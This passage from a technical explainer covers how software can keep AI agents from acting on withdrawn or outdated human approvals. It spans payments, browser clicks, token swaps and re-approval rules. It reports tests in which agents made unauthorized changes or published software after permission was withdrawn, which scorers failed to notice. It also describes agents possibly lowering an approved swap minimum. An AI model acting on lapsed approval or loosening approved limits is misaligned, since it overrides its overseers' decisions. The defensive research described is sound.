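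How much of the data a version number covers affects which approved actions are refused. In one LangChain test, a person approved two changes to a ticket at once, when it was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which made the second approval stale. LangChain alone applied the second change in all five runs, but LangChain with the added check refused it in all five. A person who approves two changes at once probably expects both to happen, so a company might prefer to treat them as one action. Changing a field that the agent had never read also caused refusals, because the policy covered the whole ticket. In a separate test, version numbers that covered only the relevant facts allowed all nine harmless cases that a service-wide counter refused.

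### Reservations between two services

The single transaction works when the approval and the invoice are in the same database. Many companies keep them in different services, and a lock in one can't keep an approval in the other from changing. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one exact action:

1. The approval service checks that the approval is live and the other conditions hold.
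2. It issues a reservation that names the payment, the invoice version, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The payment service verifies the reservation and checks that the invoice is still at the named version.
4. In the same transaction, it records the nonce as used and writes the payment order.

Santos-Grueiro tested this design against simpler ones in 300 runs, with a ticket in one service and its approval in another:

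| Check before the change | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| `If-Match` on the ticket | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Rereading both services, then writing | Refused | Change goes through |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the bottom-right case, the withdrawal came after a first check but before the approval service issued the reservation. Once the service has issued the reservation, a withdrawal comes too late to block the payment. If the reservation lasts ten seconds and the manager withdraws her approval two seconds in, the payment can still go out during the remaining eight.

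Clock errors can lengthen this period. If each clock can be off by up to a given amount, the payment service may accept the reservation for its stated lifetime plus twice that amount. For example, if the approval service's clock is one second fast and the payment service's clock is one second slow, the ten-second reservation works for twelve seconds.

A company can keep the reservation period short. With two cloud servers in the same zone and 16 client processes working on different records, 96.75% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, one succeeded and the others failed because the record's version had changed, so a longer reservation wouldn't have helped them.

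Where even a fraction of a second's delay is too long, the check for revoked approval has to happen at the execution point. Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes *CONTINUITY*, a system that carries security facts from one agent control to the next and checks whether a permit has been revoked since it was issued. The execution point then needs access to current revocation records, and an outage that cuts off that access can stop every payment.

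### Can the agent notice the change itself?

Telling the agent not to act on a withdrawn approval would be simpler than changing the payment service. Santos-Grueiro tested such instructions with 18 tasks and five models. They allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent received either no signal, a notice of what the owner had done, or a status tool that it could use at any time.

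Each model had 36 runs per condition, two for each task. The table shows how many ended with the task completed through an unauthorized change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused many of its runs under a cyber misuse rule that also blocks harmless security work. The refusals varied by task, so the remaining runs are not a representative sample and can't be compared fairly with the other models' runs.

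The first column partly reflects what the agents could know, because without a signal their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even in those 14 cases, GPT made 8 unauthorized changes and Sonnet made 9.

Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen often sent its change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped mainly when the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

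Ordinary measures of success can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro also took three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the models made the unauthorized change in all three of their runs, and the official scorer gave full marks each time because it checked only the final database.

Some agents get no chance to notice that permission or conditions have changed. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the framework ran the approved call as soon as it resumed, without giving the model another turn. All 28 changes that the models requested went through, even though the owner had already changed the approval or the ticket. In matching runs, a check that Santos-Grueiro added just before the tool call blocked all 28.

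### Publishing software after a withdrawn approval

A longer test used OpenHands, the coding-agent toolkit. Agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to the live system, but the owner silently withdrew permission to publish before that last step. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each ran the task four times. All 12 unauthorized publications went through when the release service checked only that the code and its destination were still at the expected versions, and none went through when it also checked the permission.

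The code passed its tests in all of these runs, so more thorough testing wouldn't have revealed the missing permission. None of the three models checked the status before first trying to publish, although the instructions named a command for checking it.

After the refusal, the agents published to a test system for which they had separate permission in 11 of the 12 protected runs, and in the other they stopped. The instructions had told them about this alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents can find a permitted route by themselves. Qwen and Gemma usually failed to finish even when nobody withdrew permission, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

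*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested a wider range of permission changes, using scenarios that included simulated payments. Approvals expired, policies changed, and the authorization service became unavailable. A check that relied on the earlier permission refused none of the 112 outdated operations, while one that confirmed permission again before each sensitive operation refused all of them. Agents could still recover in all 16 cases where permission remained valid, and in another 16 after fetching fresh evidence. These were scripted tests on one machine, so they don't show how quickly a withdrawal of permission would reach every part of a large company.

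### Early work on the agent's own checks

Early research on this problem focused on the agent's plan. In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong tested three remedies on TOCTOU-Bench, their set of 66 tasks. Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with a gap between reading and acting reduced the number of such plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of those in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Fusing pairs of calls shortened the gap, as described earlier.

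Together, the three remedies reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The gain was modest, partly because the monitor had only descriptions of the tools. A check at the execution point compares the facts whenever an action is about to run, so it doesn't have to predict which plans are risky.

### Measuring refusals of valid actions

A service that refuses every payment never makes an unauthorized one, so a useful test has to count both kinds of error. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, did this with 10,302 proposed actions. A separate program changed the circumstances after approval, which left 4,403 actions invalid and 5,899 valid:

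| What the system compared at execution | Invalid actions that ran | Valid actions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it checked only at approval | 4,403 | 5,899 |
| The action | 2,665 | 5,899 |
| The permission and related facts | 1,719 | 5,899 |
| Both | 0 | 5,899 |

Comparing only the action, which is roughly what a payload digest does, missed about 61% of the invalid actions in this test. That share depends on the mix of changes tested, so it isn't an estimate for real companies.

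Shu also tested the system on attacks from *CONTINUITY*, which cover more kinds of failure. The system let through invalid effects in 25% of the 2,560 attacks, while *CONTINUITY* itself let through none. Most of the failures involved facts that Shu's system didn't compare, such as where data had come from. The system correctly handled the changes it was designed for and allowed all 700 harmless actions.

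### Facts the policy leaves out

The same weakness can affect the invoice. Suppose the company's policy requires a live approval, an unchanged account and invoice version 7. If the accounting software stores credit notes separately and doesn't change the invoice's version, every check passes and the company pays EUR 300.00 too much, because the policy doesn't require a check for credit notes. Whoever writes the policy should first ask the manager which changes would make her withdraw her approval.

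Including every available fact in the check can make the system refuse valid actions. An early version of Shu's system did this because it compared an internal identifier that another program sometimes regenerated without changing anyone's permission. For the invoice, the payment should stop if the supplier's account number has changed, but not if only the phone number has. Some facts are also hard to express as a version number, such as what a web page showed when the person approved a click.

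### Actions that bypass the check

The check protects only payments that pass through it. If the agent also has the password for the company's online banking, or an old program can still write payment orders directly, payments can bypass the check even after approval is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro's proofs explicitly assume that no such route exists. The company should give the bank credentials only to the payment service and remove them from everything else, including old emergency scripts.

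## Web pages that change between approval and click

An agent that works through a browser often has no structured payment to hash. Suppose the company's bank offers only a website. The agent opens the payment form, types in EUR 1,240.00 and the supplier's account number, and asks the finance manager whether it may click "Pay". The tool call she approves specifies only a click on a button or a point on the screen. If a script on the page replaced the account number between her approval and the click, a digest of that call would still match.

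The page also belongs to the bank, so the company can't give the form a version number or lock it while the manager decides. Banners load, sessions expire and figures refresh during that time, as they do while the model is processing.

### Seconds for the model, minutes for the manager

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, April 2026) measured the time between an agent's screenshot and its action on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a real desktop. With Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions, the mean was 6.51 seconds and the range was 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. These runs required no human approval. The manager took 20 minutes on Monday, more than 180 times the mean in these runs.

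A delay of even a few seconds can make an agent's action wrong. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, ran an ordinary agent on 100 OSWorld tasks and classed 17.4% of its steps as stale, meaning the action was right for the screen the agent had seen but wrong by the time the agent acted. OSWorld's screens are mostly static, so the share may well be higher on a busy shopping site.

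### Ten browser agents on changing pages

In March 2026 Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built themselves and five real sites, including eBay, Amazon and Yahoo Finance. The pages changed in three ways:

| What changed | Example | Agents that made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
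| Data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Time limits | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes select an element of the page instead of a point on the screen, so a pop-up in the same place doesn't receive their click. This doesn't help when the button stays the same and the price next to it changes.

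Jiang and colleagues then added a check just before execution. When the agent looks at the page, the software starts two monitors built into browsers. One records changes to the page's elements, text and important attributes, such as where a link leads. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. If neither monitor has recorded a change by the time of the check, the software runs the action. Otherwise, it cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

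They tested the check on a sample agent from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent made the mistake at least once in every case without the check, and never with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, hardly noticeable next to the model's processing time.

Browsers offer no way to do the check and the click in one step, so about 0.13 seconds remained between them. Jiang and colleagues timed page changes to hit that interval and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with one timing method and 3 of 1,000 with another.

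The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because every test page changed in a way that mattered, and the check cancels the action after almost any change. The test therefore couldn't measure how often the check would stop a harmless click. The researchers acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can cause unnecessary stops. If the monitors ran during the manager's 20 minutes, a page with a live banner would nearly always have changed, and the agent could rarely click "Pay".

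### Telling a refreshed banner from a changed payee

Xu tried comparing screenshots instead. Just before a click, the software takes a new screenshot, compares it with the old one, first around the target and then across the rest of the screen, and looks for suspicious new windows. This caught all 180 visible changes in the main tests and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs. But it missed 44 of 45 changes that left no visible trace, and caught the other only by coincidence. Xu proposes adding the missing check, a comparison of the page's underlying structure.

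The false alarms appeared on pages with moving content. When Su and colleagues applied the same screenshot check to 49 web tasks on such pages, the agent's success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. The size of the drop is uncertain because results varied by about four percentage points between runs. False alarms are a plausible cause, since the check can't use pixels alone to distinguish a harmless dashboard refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

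Their own system, NightWatch, uses a small model to monitor the screen and answer fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the agent's target is still there. It raised the success rate to 44.2%. When Su and colleagues switched off the part that cancels outdated actions, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. NightWatch is a good way to avoid clicking the wrong thing, but its questions are the same for every application, and none covers whether the account number is still the one the manager approved.

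Immediately before an agent acts, code in Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, compares the live page with the agent's last view of it. If the comparison fails, the browser blocks the action and logs "TOCTOU Check Failed". For a click at a screen position, Chromium checks that the position still belongs to the same frame, a section of the page that may come from another site. It skips this comparison if it has no earlier view of the page. The check doesn't compare prices or payees.

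A better approach is to separate where the button is from what it does. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had an agent click a balloon that drifted across the screen while the model was thinking. They compared three ways of dealing with the movement, with 100 trials of each:

| Balloon's speed | Keep the original click | Ask the model again | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
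| 2 pixels per second | 100 hits | 0 hits | 100 hits |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 hits | 0 hits | 100 hits |

At the lower speed, asking the model again turned success into failure, because the balloon moved while the model was thinking a second time. Updating the position took about a millisecond.

Once the manager has approved a payment, the software can update the button's position as often as needed, because the approval didn't depend on the coordinates. But changing the amount or account requires a new approval. Chen and Wang's method also replaces typed values, such as an expired login code, so a payment system using it would have to exclude the approved fields from replacement.

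The approval should therefore cover only the payment details, and the software should handle the click. After the manager's 20-minute delay, the software can load a fresh page, fill in the form from the approved record, compare the fields with that record and click the button wherever it now is. A refreshed banner or an expired session then doesn't require a second approval from her.

### The Verifiable Action Card

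In September 2026 *The Verifiable Action Card* combined a faithful display with a comparison of this kind, inside a working browser. It handles a payment in four steps:

1. When the agent is about to submit a form, trusted code reads the recipient, the amount and the address to which the form will send its data. It reads hidden fields as well.
2. The browser shows these details on a card in its own window, outside the page, so the page can't alter them. The most prominent button is "Deny".
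3. The card adds a warning if the user's instruction didn't mention the recipient or the amount, or didn't ask for anything to be submitted.
4. If the user approves, the code inspects the request as it leaves the browser. If the recipient or amount differs from the approved one, the browser cancels the action and shows the card again.

The fourth step closes a gap in the check by Jiang and colleagues. Scripts on the page can still change the form after the click, but the comparison uses the resulting request, which includes any such changes.

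The evaluation consisted of 293 trials with five language models:

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary confirmation repeated the button's label, which the page controls. If a button labeled "Save draft" sent a transfer, the approver saw only "Save draft". The card hardly reduced the number of completed tasks, and it never blocked a legitimate one. The agents would probably have failed most of the unfinished tasks anyway.

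But the approver was a script that refused every action with a warning, so the 0% shows only that the warnings appeared when they should have. It doesn't show that a busy manager would heed them. The 24 scenarios included 13 attacks, and only two of the five models ran the full set. Changing pages have not yet been tested systematically. The paper describes only one scenario in which the payee changes after approval. The final comparison caught the change, but the ordinary confirmation let it through.

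The main description of the final comparison covers only the recipient and amount, although the security analysis also lists the operation and destination. Under either description, the payment date and invoice reference could change unnoticed. The code recognizes fields largely by names such as "iban" and "amount". If a form calls the account number "field_17", the card might show no recipient, and the comparison would have no recipient to check. A company that uses only a few sites could avoid this by telling the software what each field on those sites contains.

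### After the request leaves the browser

The company's software can't inspect anything after the outgoing request, but the money moves only when the bank's server acts on that request. If the form names a saved payee such as "supplier 4471", the browser can't detect whether someone has changed the bank account linked to that payee. Similarly, a shop's order form may contain only an item number and a quantity, and the server supplies the price.

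Keeping a version number for the page doesn't solve this. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud services and personal devices, numbers its snapshots of a page and refuses an action based on a superseded one. In a small test, it refused the outdated action when the software had taken a new snapshot after the page changed, but allowed it when there was no new snapshot, because the old number was still the latest. The company gets even less warning from a bank's website when the bank's own records change.

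A site can narrow the gap by showing current values on its last page before the action. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a clinic booking site that moved an appointment to another location after the agent had read the old one. The agent could look up the new location at any time, but what the final page showed made a large difference to Claude Opus 5:

| What the final page showed | Correct bookings |
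|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

In a second task, an insurance limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 rechecked the limit without any help and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, and 9 of 10 when the final page showed the current policy, but that gain wasn't statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. A company can't rely on a model to recheck the limit, so its software should read the final page and compare it with the approved record. Even then, the values can change before the server acts.

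Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers let an agent submit an action together with a condition, such as a digest of the relevant parts of the page. The browser would perform the action only if the condition still held. This would remove the 0.13 seconds between check and click. It wouldn't catch changes that exist only on the server, because the browser can check only what the page contains.

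If the bank offers a programming interface, the company should use that instead of the website. The request contains the amount and account directly, and no pop-up can interfere. More importantly, a server that supports conditions can check them in the same step as the payment, as described in the previous section. An interface without such conditions still gives the company a payload to hash, but the gap on the server remains.

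If the bank has only a website, its authentication app is the next best option, because dynamic linking ties the manager's confirmation to the amount and payee. The agent should fill in the form and leave that confirmation to her. Many other website actions, such as sending a message or deleting an account, have no such step, so the comparison with the outgoing request is usually the last protection.

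## Price limits and deadlines in decentralized exchange swaps

A decentralized exchange trades digital tokens without a broker, using a program on a blockchain called a smart contract. The company can send its conditions along with the order, and the contract checks them in the same step as it makes the trade. On a bank's website, by contrast, the price or account behind a form can change after the company's software has checked the page.

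Suppose the company keeps some money in the digital dollar USDC, and its agent asks the finance manager to approve swapping 30,000 USDC for ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The price keeps moving until the trade runs, so an approval for an exact amount of ETH would almost always fail. The manager therefore approves paying 30,000 USDC for at least a stated amount of ETH, provided the ETH arrives by a stated time. These limits are part of the payload, so a digest still protects them.

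### How a pool sets the price

Uniswap, a large decentralized exchange, trades from pools. Each pool holds two tokens, which other people have deposited in return for a share of the trading fees. In version 2 of Uniswap, the contract sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant, apart from fees. For a pool with `x` USDC and `y` ETH, a payment of `a` USDC and a fee `f`, the buyer receives:

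```
output = y × (1 − f) × a / (x + (1 − f) × a)
```

With 3,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH in the pool and a fee of 0.3%, the manager's swap gives:

```
payment after the fee = 0.997 × 30,000 = 29,910 USDC
output = 1,000 × 29,910 / (3,000,000 + 29,910) = 9.8716 ETH
```

At the pool's starting price of 3,000 USDC per ETH, the money would have bought 10 ETH. The fee accounts for 0.03 ETH of the difference. The other 0.098 ETH is due to price impact, the rise in price as the order takes ETH out of the pool. After the swap, the price is about 3,060 USDC.

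Uniswap's *Swaps* distinguishes price impact from slippage, which is the change in price while an order waits. The manager can see the expected price impact in the quote, but she can't know the slippage in advance.

### The minimum output and the deadline

A new transaction waits with others until somebody includes it in a block, the batch in which the blockchain executes transactions. Other people's trades may change the pool first. The user therefore chooses a slippage tolerance, the largest acceptable shortfall from the quote, and the software converts it into a minimum output:

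| Tolerance | Minimum output | Most the company can lose relative to the quote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.8222 ETH | 0.0494 ETH, or about 148 USDC |
| 5% | 9.3780 ETH | 0.4936 ETH, or about 1,481 USDC |

The USDC values assume 3,000 USDC per ETH. If the swap would return less than the minimum, the contract cancels it and the company keeps its USDC but still pays a network fee.

A company that needs exactly 10 ETH for an invoice can instead fix the output amount and set a maximum payment. In this pool, 10 ETH would cost 30,394 USDC, so a 0.5% tolerance would make the maximum 30,546 USDC.

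The deadline is necessary because a minimum goes out of date. Suppose the swap gets stuck for a day and ETH falls to 2,500 USDC. The company's 30,000 USDC would now buy about 11.83 ETH in this pool, but the contract would still accept as little as 9.8222 ETH. The company could end up with ETH worth about 24,600 USDC, a much larger loss than the 0.5% it agreed to. With a 20-minute deadline, the contract would have rejected the swap.

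### Trading ahead of a pending order

Waiting transactions are usually public, so trading bots can read the manager's minimum before her swap runs. In a sandwich attack, a bot buys ETH just before her swap, which raises the price she pays, and sells it just after.

With a 5% tolerance, the formula above implies that a bot could buy ETH with about 78,440 USDC before the manager's swap, reducing her output to exactly 9.3780 ETH. The bot would then sell the ETH it bought for about 79,490 USDC, a profit of roughly 1,050 USDC before network fees. With a 0.5% tolerance, the profit would be about 105 USDC. The manager's swap succeeds in both cases because the result is within the approved range.

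*Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) proves that the bot's profit can't exceed the victim's loss. Part of the loss goes to the pool's depositors, who collect fees on the extra trades.

They also cite a count of at least 64,217 ETH earned from such attacks between May 2020 and May 2021. More recently, in 2025, a trader swapped about $733,000 of USDC and received only about $19,000 of USDT because of a sandwich attack, according to *Crypto Whale Beached, Loses Nearly $50 Million Swapping USDT For AAVE* (2026). Both tokens are worth about a dollar, so even a 5% tolerance on a fair quote would have stopped that trade.

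Some pools can make the attack less profitable. OpenZeppelin's *Uniswap Hooks v1.1.0 RC 1 Audit* describes an add-on that never gives a trade a better price than the pool offered at the start of the block. Within that block, a bot then can't sell at the higher price that the victim's purchase created. The add-on protects only trades in pools that use it.

### Choosing a tolerance

A very tight limit leaves a bot little to take, but ordinary price movements will cause more trades to fail. Each failure costs part of a network fee, and the price may be worse on the next attempt. Heimbach and Wattenhofer propose choosing the tolerance in three steps:

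1. Calculate the tolerance below which an attack can't pay. A bot needs two trades, so this is two network fees divided by the value of the quoted output.
2. Calculate the tolerance at which the expected cost of failed trades equals the cost of an attack. If each attempt fails with probability `p`, the expected number of failures is `p / (1 − p)`. The method estimates `p` from the pool's last 2,000 blocks.
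3. If the first number is higher, set the tolerance just below it. Otherwise use the second number and accept that a bot may attack.

With a network fee of $4 per trade, the first step gives a threshold of about 0.027% for the manager's swap. This threshold is cautious because it ignores the pool's own fees, which also reduce a bot's profit. Lower network fees reduce the threshold further because they make trades cheaper for attackers as well as ordinary users.

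The researchers simulated trades in each of 120,000 blocks from January 2021 and compared their method with the fixed tolerance of 0.5% that Uniswap then suggested. These are the results for the pool of USDC and ETH:

| Trade size | Failed, fixed 0.5% | Attacked, fixed 0.5% | Failed, new method | Attacked, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 253 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 253 | 119,747 | 6,814 | 0 |
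| $100,000 | 253 | 119,747 | 14,697 | 101,371 |

For the $10,000 trade, the method avoided attacks entirely, but the trade failed in nearly 6% of blocks. Even so, the average cost of attacks and failures fell from about $51 to $1.44 per trade. At $100,000, the method couldn't prevent most attacks in this busy pool, but it limited how much each one could take. In a quieter pool, bots attacked fewer than 3% of trades of that size.

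The simulation assumed that bots attacked every trade that could be worth attacking, so it overstates how often they would have succeeded. Still, it shows that no single percentage tolerance suits every trade. Some websites now adjust the tolerance to the order's size and the tokens' volatility.

### Limits that the contract calculates too late

A contract can enforce a minimum and a deadline and still give no protection, if it calculates them when the swap runs.

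Suppose a contract gets a quote from the pool, subtracts 0.5% and immediately makes the swap with that minimum. If a bot has already pushed the output down to 5 ETH, the quote is 5 ETH and the contract accepts any output of at least 4.975 ETH. The minimum and the output both come from the manipulated price, so the contract never compares the output with the 9.8716 ETH that the manager saw.

In an audit competition for the payment app Belong, the reviewer kaysoft (2025) reported that the app calculated its minimum swap output during the transaction itself (*calculating slippage for swap onchain does not prevent slippage loss*). In a test, a large purchase just before the swap cut the output from 1.87 tokens to about 0.000002, and the swap still went through. The proposed fix is to calculate the minimum before sending the transaction and pass it to the contract as a fixed number. *Incorrect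 swap logic in _protocolWithdraw*, a finding by the security firm Zellic about a different product, explains that no slippage can occur between a quote and a swap in the same transaction, so a slippage margin there serves no purpose.

Uniswap's *Implement a Swap* tells developers to take the price from outside the pool, ideally the one the trader observed before sending the order. If that isn't possible, the contract should use an oracle, a separate source of prices on the blockchain.

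Deadlines can fail in the same way. The exchange rejects a swap if the block's timestamp is later than the deadline. If a contract fills in the current block's timestamp as the deadline, the exchange compares that time with itself, and the check passes even if the transaction has waited a week. CodeHawks' *Using block.timestamp for swap deadline offers no protection* (2023) rates this a medium-severity flaw, because a validator (a computer that helps produce blocks) could hold the swap back until a more profitable moment.

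A deadline doesn't protect the user if the contract calculates it from the current block's time, even if the contract adds a few minutes. Zellic's *Uniswap liquidity provision has unnecessary deadline* describes a contract that set the deadline to two minutes after the current block's time, so the deadline was still two minutes away however long the transaction had waited. Zellic recommended that the user's software choose the deadline and include it in the data the user signs, and the developers fixed the contract.

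Developers can pick up both habits from official examples. The sample code in *Implement a Swap* passes the current block's time as the deadline, which is safe only if something else in the transaction checks a time that the user chose. Uniswap's *Single Swaps* sets the minimum output to zero in its example, though it warns that this is a significant risk in real use.

### Signed orders in CoW Swap

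In CoW Swap, another trading service, the user signs an order instead of a finished transaction. The manager's order might offer 30,000 USDC for at least 9.8222 ETH until 10:40. Outside traders known as solvers compete in an auction to fill the order. The winner chooses the route, which may pass through several exchanges, and sends the transaction. CoW Swap's contract rejects the transaction if the order has expired or the output is below the signed limit.

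The signature therefore holds the solver to the result but lets it choose the route. This suits a human approver, who can judge whether 9.8222 ETH is a fair return for 30,000 USDC but has little reason to care which pools the solver uses. The auction also gives solvers a reason to offer more than the minimum, but the limit still matters because the auction can't guarantee a good price.

### A limit based on a bad quote

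On March 12, 2026, a user swapped about $50.4 million of USDT for AAVE tokens worth about $36,000. The user placed the order on the website of Aave, a lending service that also offers swaps through CoW Swap. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that the two organizations' accounts largely agree on the basic facts.

The problem began with the quote, when CoW Swap's software rejected the best offers from solvers because of an outdated cap on the computation a trade could use. Those offers would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%. At the market price, the money being swapped was worth roughly 450,000 AAVE, but the only offer that passed was for about 329 AAVE. CoW Swap used that offer to set the order's limit.

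According to DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* (2026), an Aave engineer said the slippage tolerance was 1.21% and the user received 0.7% more than the order's terms required, so the trade was a success when judged by its limit. The engineer also said the original quote was for fewer than 140 AAVE, which doesn't match CoW Swap's figure, but the price was terrible by either figure.

A constant-product pool can quote a price for an order of any size because its formula keeps either token from running out completely. According to Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome*, the solver first exchanged the USDT for ETH worth about $38 million, then sent all of it to a pool containing only about $73,000 in total, buying nearly all of the pool's AAVE. Another solver had found a better route and won two auctions but never completed the trade.

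Coin Metrics describes a sandwich attack by a bot that earned about $10 million, but CoW Swap, according to The Block, mentioned only trades made after the swap. Either way, the user received roughly the quoted amount, so trading ahead of the order can't explain most of the loss.

Aave says its website showed a warning of a 99.9% price impact and required the user to tick a box accepting a possible total loss, which the user did on a phone. A sentence such as "You will pay $50 million and receive $36,000" might have been harder to overlook than a percentage. Aave later announced a feature that blocks swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns it off in the settings. The feature would have stopped the $50 million trade, but it would still allow a loss of 7,500 USDC on the manager's 30,000 USDC.

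A better safeguard is to compare the quote with a market price from an independent source before asking anyone to approve it. If other exchanges price ETH at 3,000 USDC, the company's software could refuse any quote below 9.8 ETH for 30,000 USDC. It would send the quote of 9.8716 ETH to the manager's phone but reject a quote of 5 ETH.

For large orders, Coin Metrics recommends excluding very small pools and splitting the order across exchanges and over time. Sending the parts to the same pool back to back would save almost nothing, because each part starts at the price where the previous one ended. The buyer has to wait between parts for other traders to bring the price back down.

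### Swaps by AI agents

Advice written for trading agents is still basic. AgentRel's *Uniswap V3 Integration Guide*, which appears to be an instruction file for agents, tells them to set the minimum output to at least 95% of the expected amount and always include a deadline. Following these rules is much better than setting no limits, but an agent that uses 95% by default would expose the manager's swap to the full 1,481 USDC loss calculated earlier.

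The manager's delay makes the price limit harder to choose. Heimbach and Wattenhofer set their tolerances assuming that a swap runs within a block or so, about 13 seconds in their data, but she may take 20 minutes to answer. A limit tight enough to discourage bots could be out of date before she taps "Approve".

The company can set one limit for the manager's approval and another for the swap itself. She might approve any result of at least 9.7 ETH within the next hour. After she approves, the software gets a new quote and sends the swap with a minimum 0.5% below that quote and a deadline a few minutes away. If the new quote is 9.85 ETH, the minimum is about 9.80 ETH, so a bot can take much less than it could with a minimum of 9.7 ETH. If 0.5% below the quote is less than 9.7 ETH, the software uses 9.7 ETH as the minimum.

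The approved minimum has to be stored where the agent can't change it. When a swap fails because the price has moved, an agent trying to finish its task may resubmit it with a lower minimum. The component that signs the company's transactions should refuse any swap with a minimum below 9.7 ETH, because the manager didn't agree to accept less.

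## When a new price or quote needs a new approval

A swap contract rejects any result below the limit that the manager approved. Most sellers offer no such safeguard, so the company's software has to determine whether her approval still covers a changed price. Suppose the agent asks to book a hotel room for EUR 200, including taxes and fees. The manager approves, but when the agent goes to pay, the room costs EUR 204.

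### Three ways to handle a changed price

The seller can hold the price for a fixed time, as currency dealers commonly do. A customer who accepts the quoted rate within that time gets it even if the market has moved. The dealer carries the risk of market moves while the customer decides, so these quotes tend to expire quickly, and one could easily expire during the manager's 20-minute delay.

The second option is to refuse the purchase after any change. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for agents that shop online, works this way when a purchase requires signed approval. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the shop compares the approved totals and items with the current ones before it completes the order. An order expires after six hours by default, but if the shop raises the price before then, the comparison still fails. European bank transfers are just as strict,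 since any change in the amount invalidates the payment code.

The third is to accept changes up to a limit. Hotels often block an estimated amount on a guest's card at check-in because they don't yet know what the guest will order from the bar. As with the groceries described earlier, the final bill can be any amount up to the one blocked.

A held price is the best of these where the seller offers it, because the manager gets exactly the price she saw. The EUR 1,240.00 invoice should follow the strict rule, since the company owes a fixed sum and a different amount probably means something is wrong. Room rates and fares change often, so a small tolerance saves the manager from approving the same booking repeatedly.

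### A rule for asking again

A company can write its tolerance as a re-approval threshold, the size of change beyond which the software must ask the person again:

```
ask again if
    new total − approved total > min(fixed sum, percentage × approved total)
or  any other material field has changed
```

Suppose the limits are EUR 5 and 5%. For the EUR 200 room, 5% is EUR 10, so the smaller limit is EUR 5 and the agent may pay up to EUR 205.

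Now suppose the first two quotes expire before the agent can finish the booking, so it gets three in a row. The result depends on which total the software uses for the comparison:

| New quote | Compared with the approved EUR 200 | Compared with the previous quote |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 204 | EUR 4 more, allowed | EUR 4 more, allowed |
| EUR 208 | EUR 8 more, ask again | EUR 4 more, allowed |
| EUR 212 | EUR 12 more, ask again | EUR 4 more, allowed |

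The comparison in the last column lets the price rise without limit through small increases. Ten more rises of EUR 4 would bring it to EUR 252, and the software would still not request a new approval. This mistake is easy to make when a program saves each new quote over the old one. The approved total should therefore have its own field, which changes only when the manager approves a new amount. If she approves EUR 208, the agent may pay up to EUR 213.

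Using the smaller of the two limits prevents large increases that either limit alone would allow. A 5% limit alone would let the price of a EUR 20,000 machine rise by EUR 1,000, while a EUR 5 limit alone would let the price of a EUR 10 cable rise by half. With these numbers, the percentage limit applies below EUR 100 and the fixed limit applies above it. A company that often buys machines would want a higher fixed limit, because EUR 5 is only 0.025% of EUR 20,000.

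The comparison has to use the full total, because a check of the room rate alone would miss a new EUR 15 cleaning fee. It also has to treat the currency as a material field, or a change from EUR 200 to GBP 200 would pass as an unchanged price.

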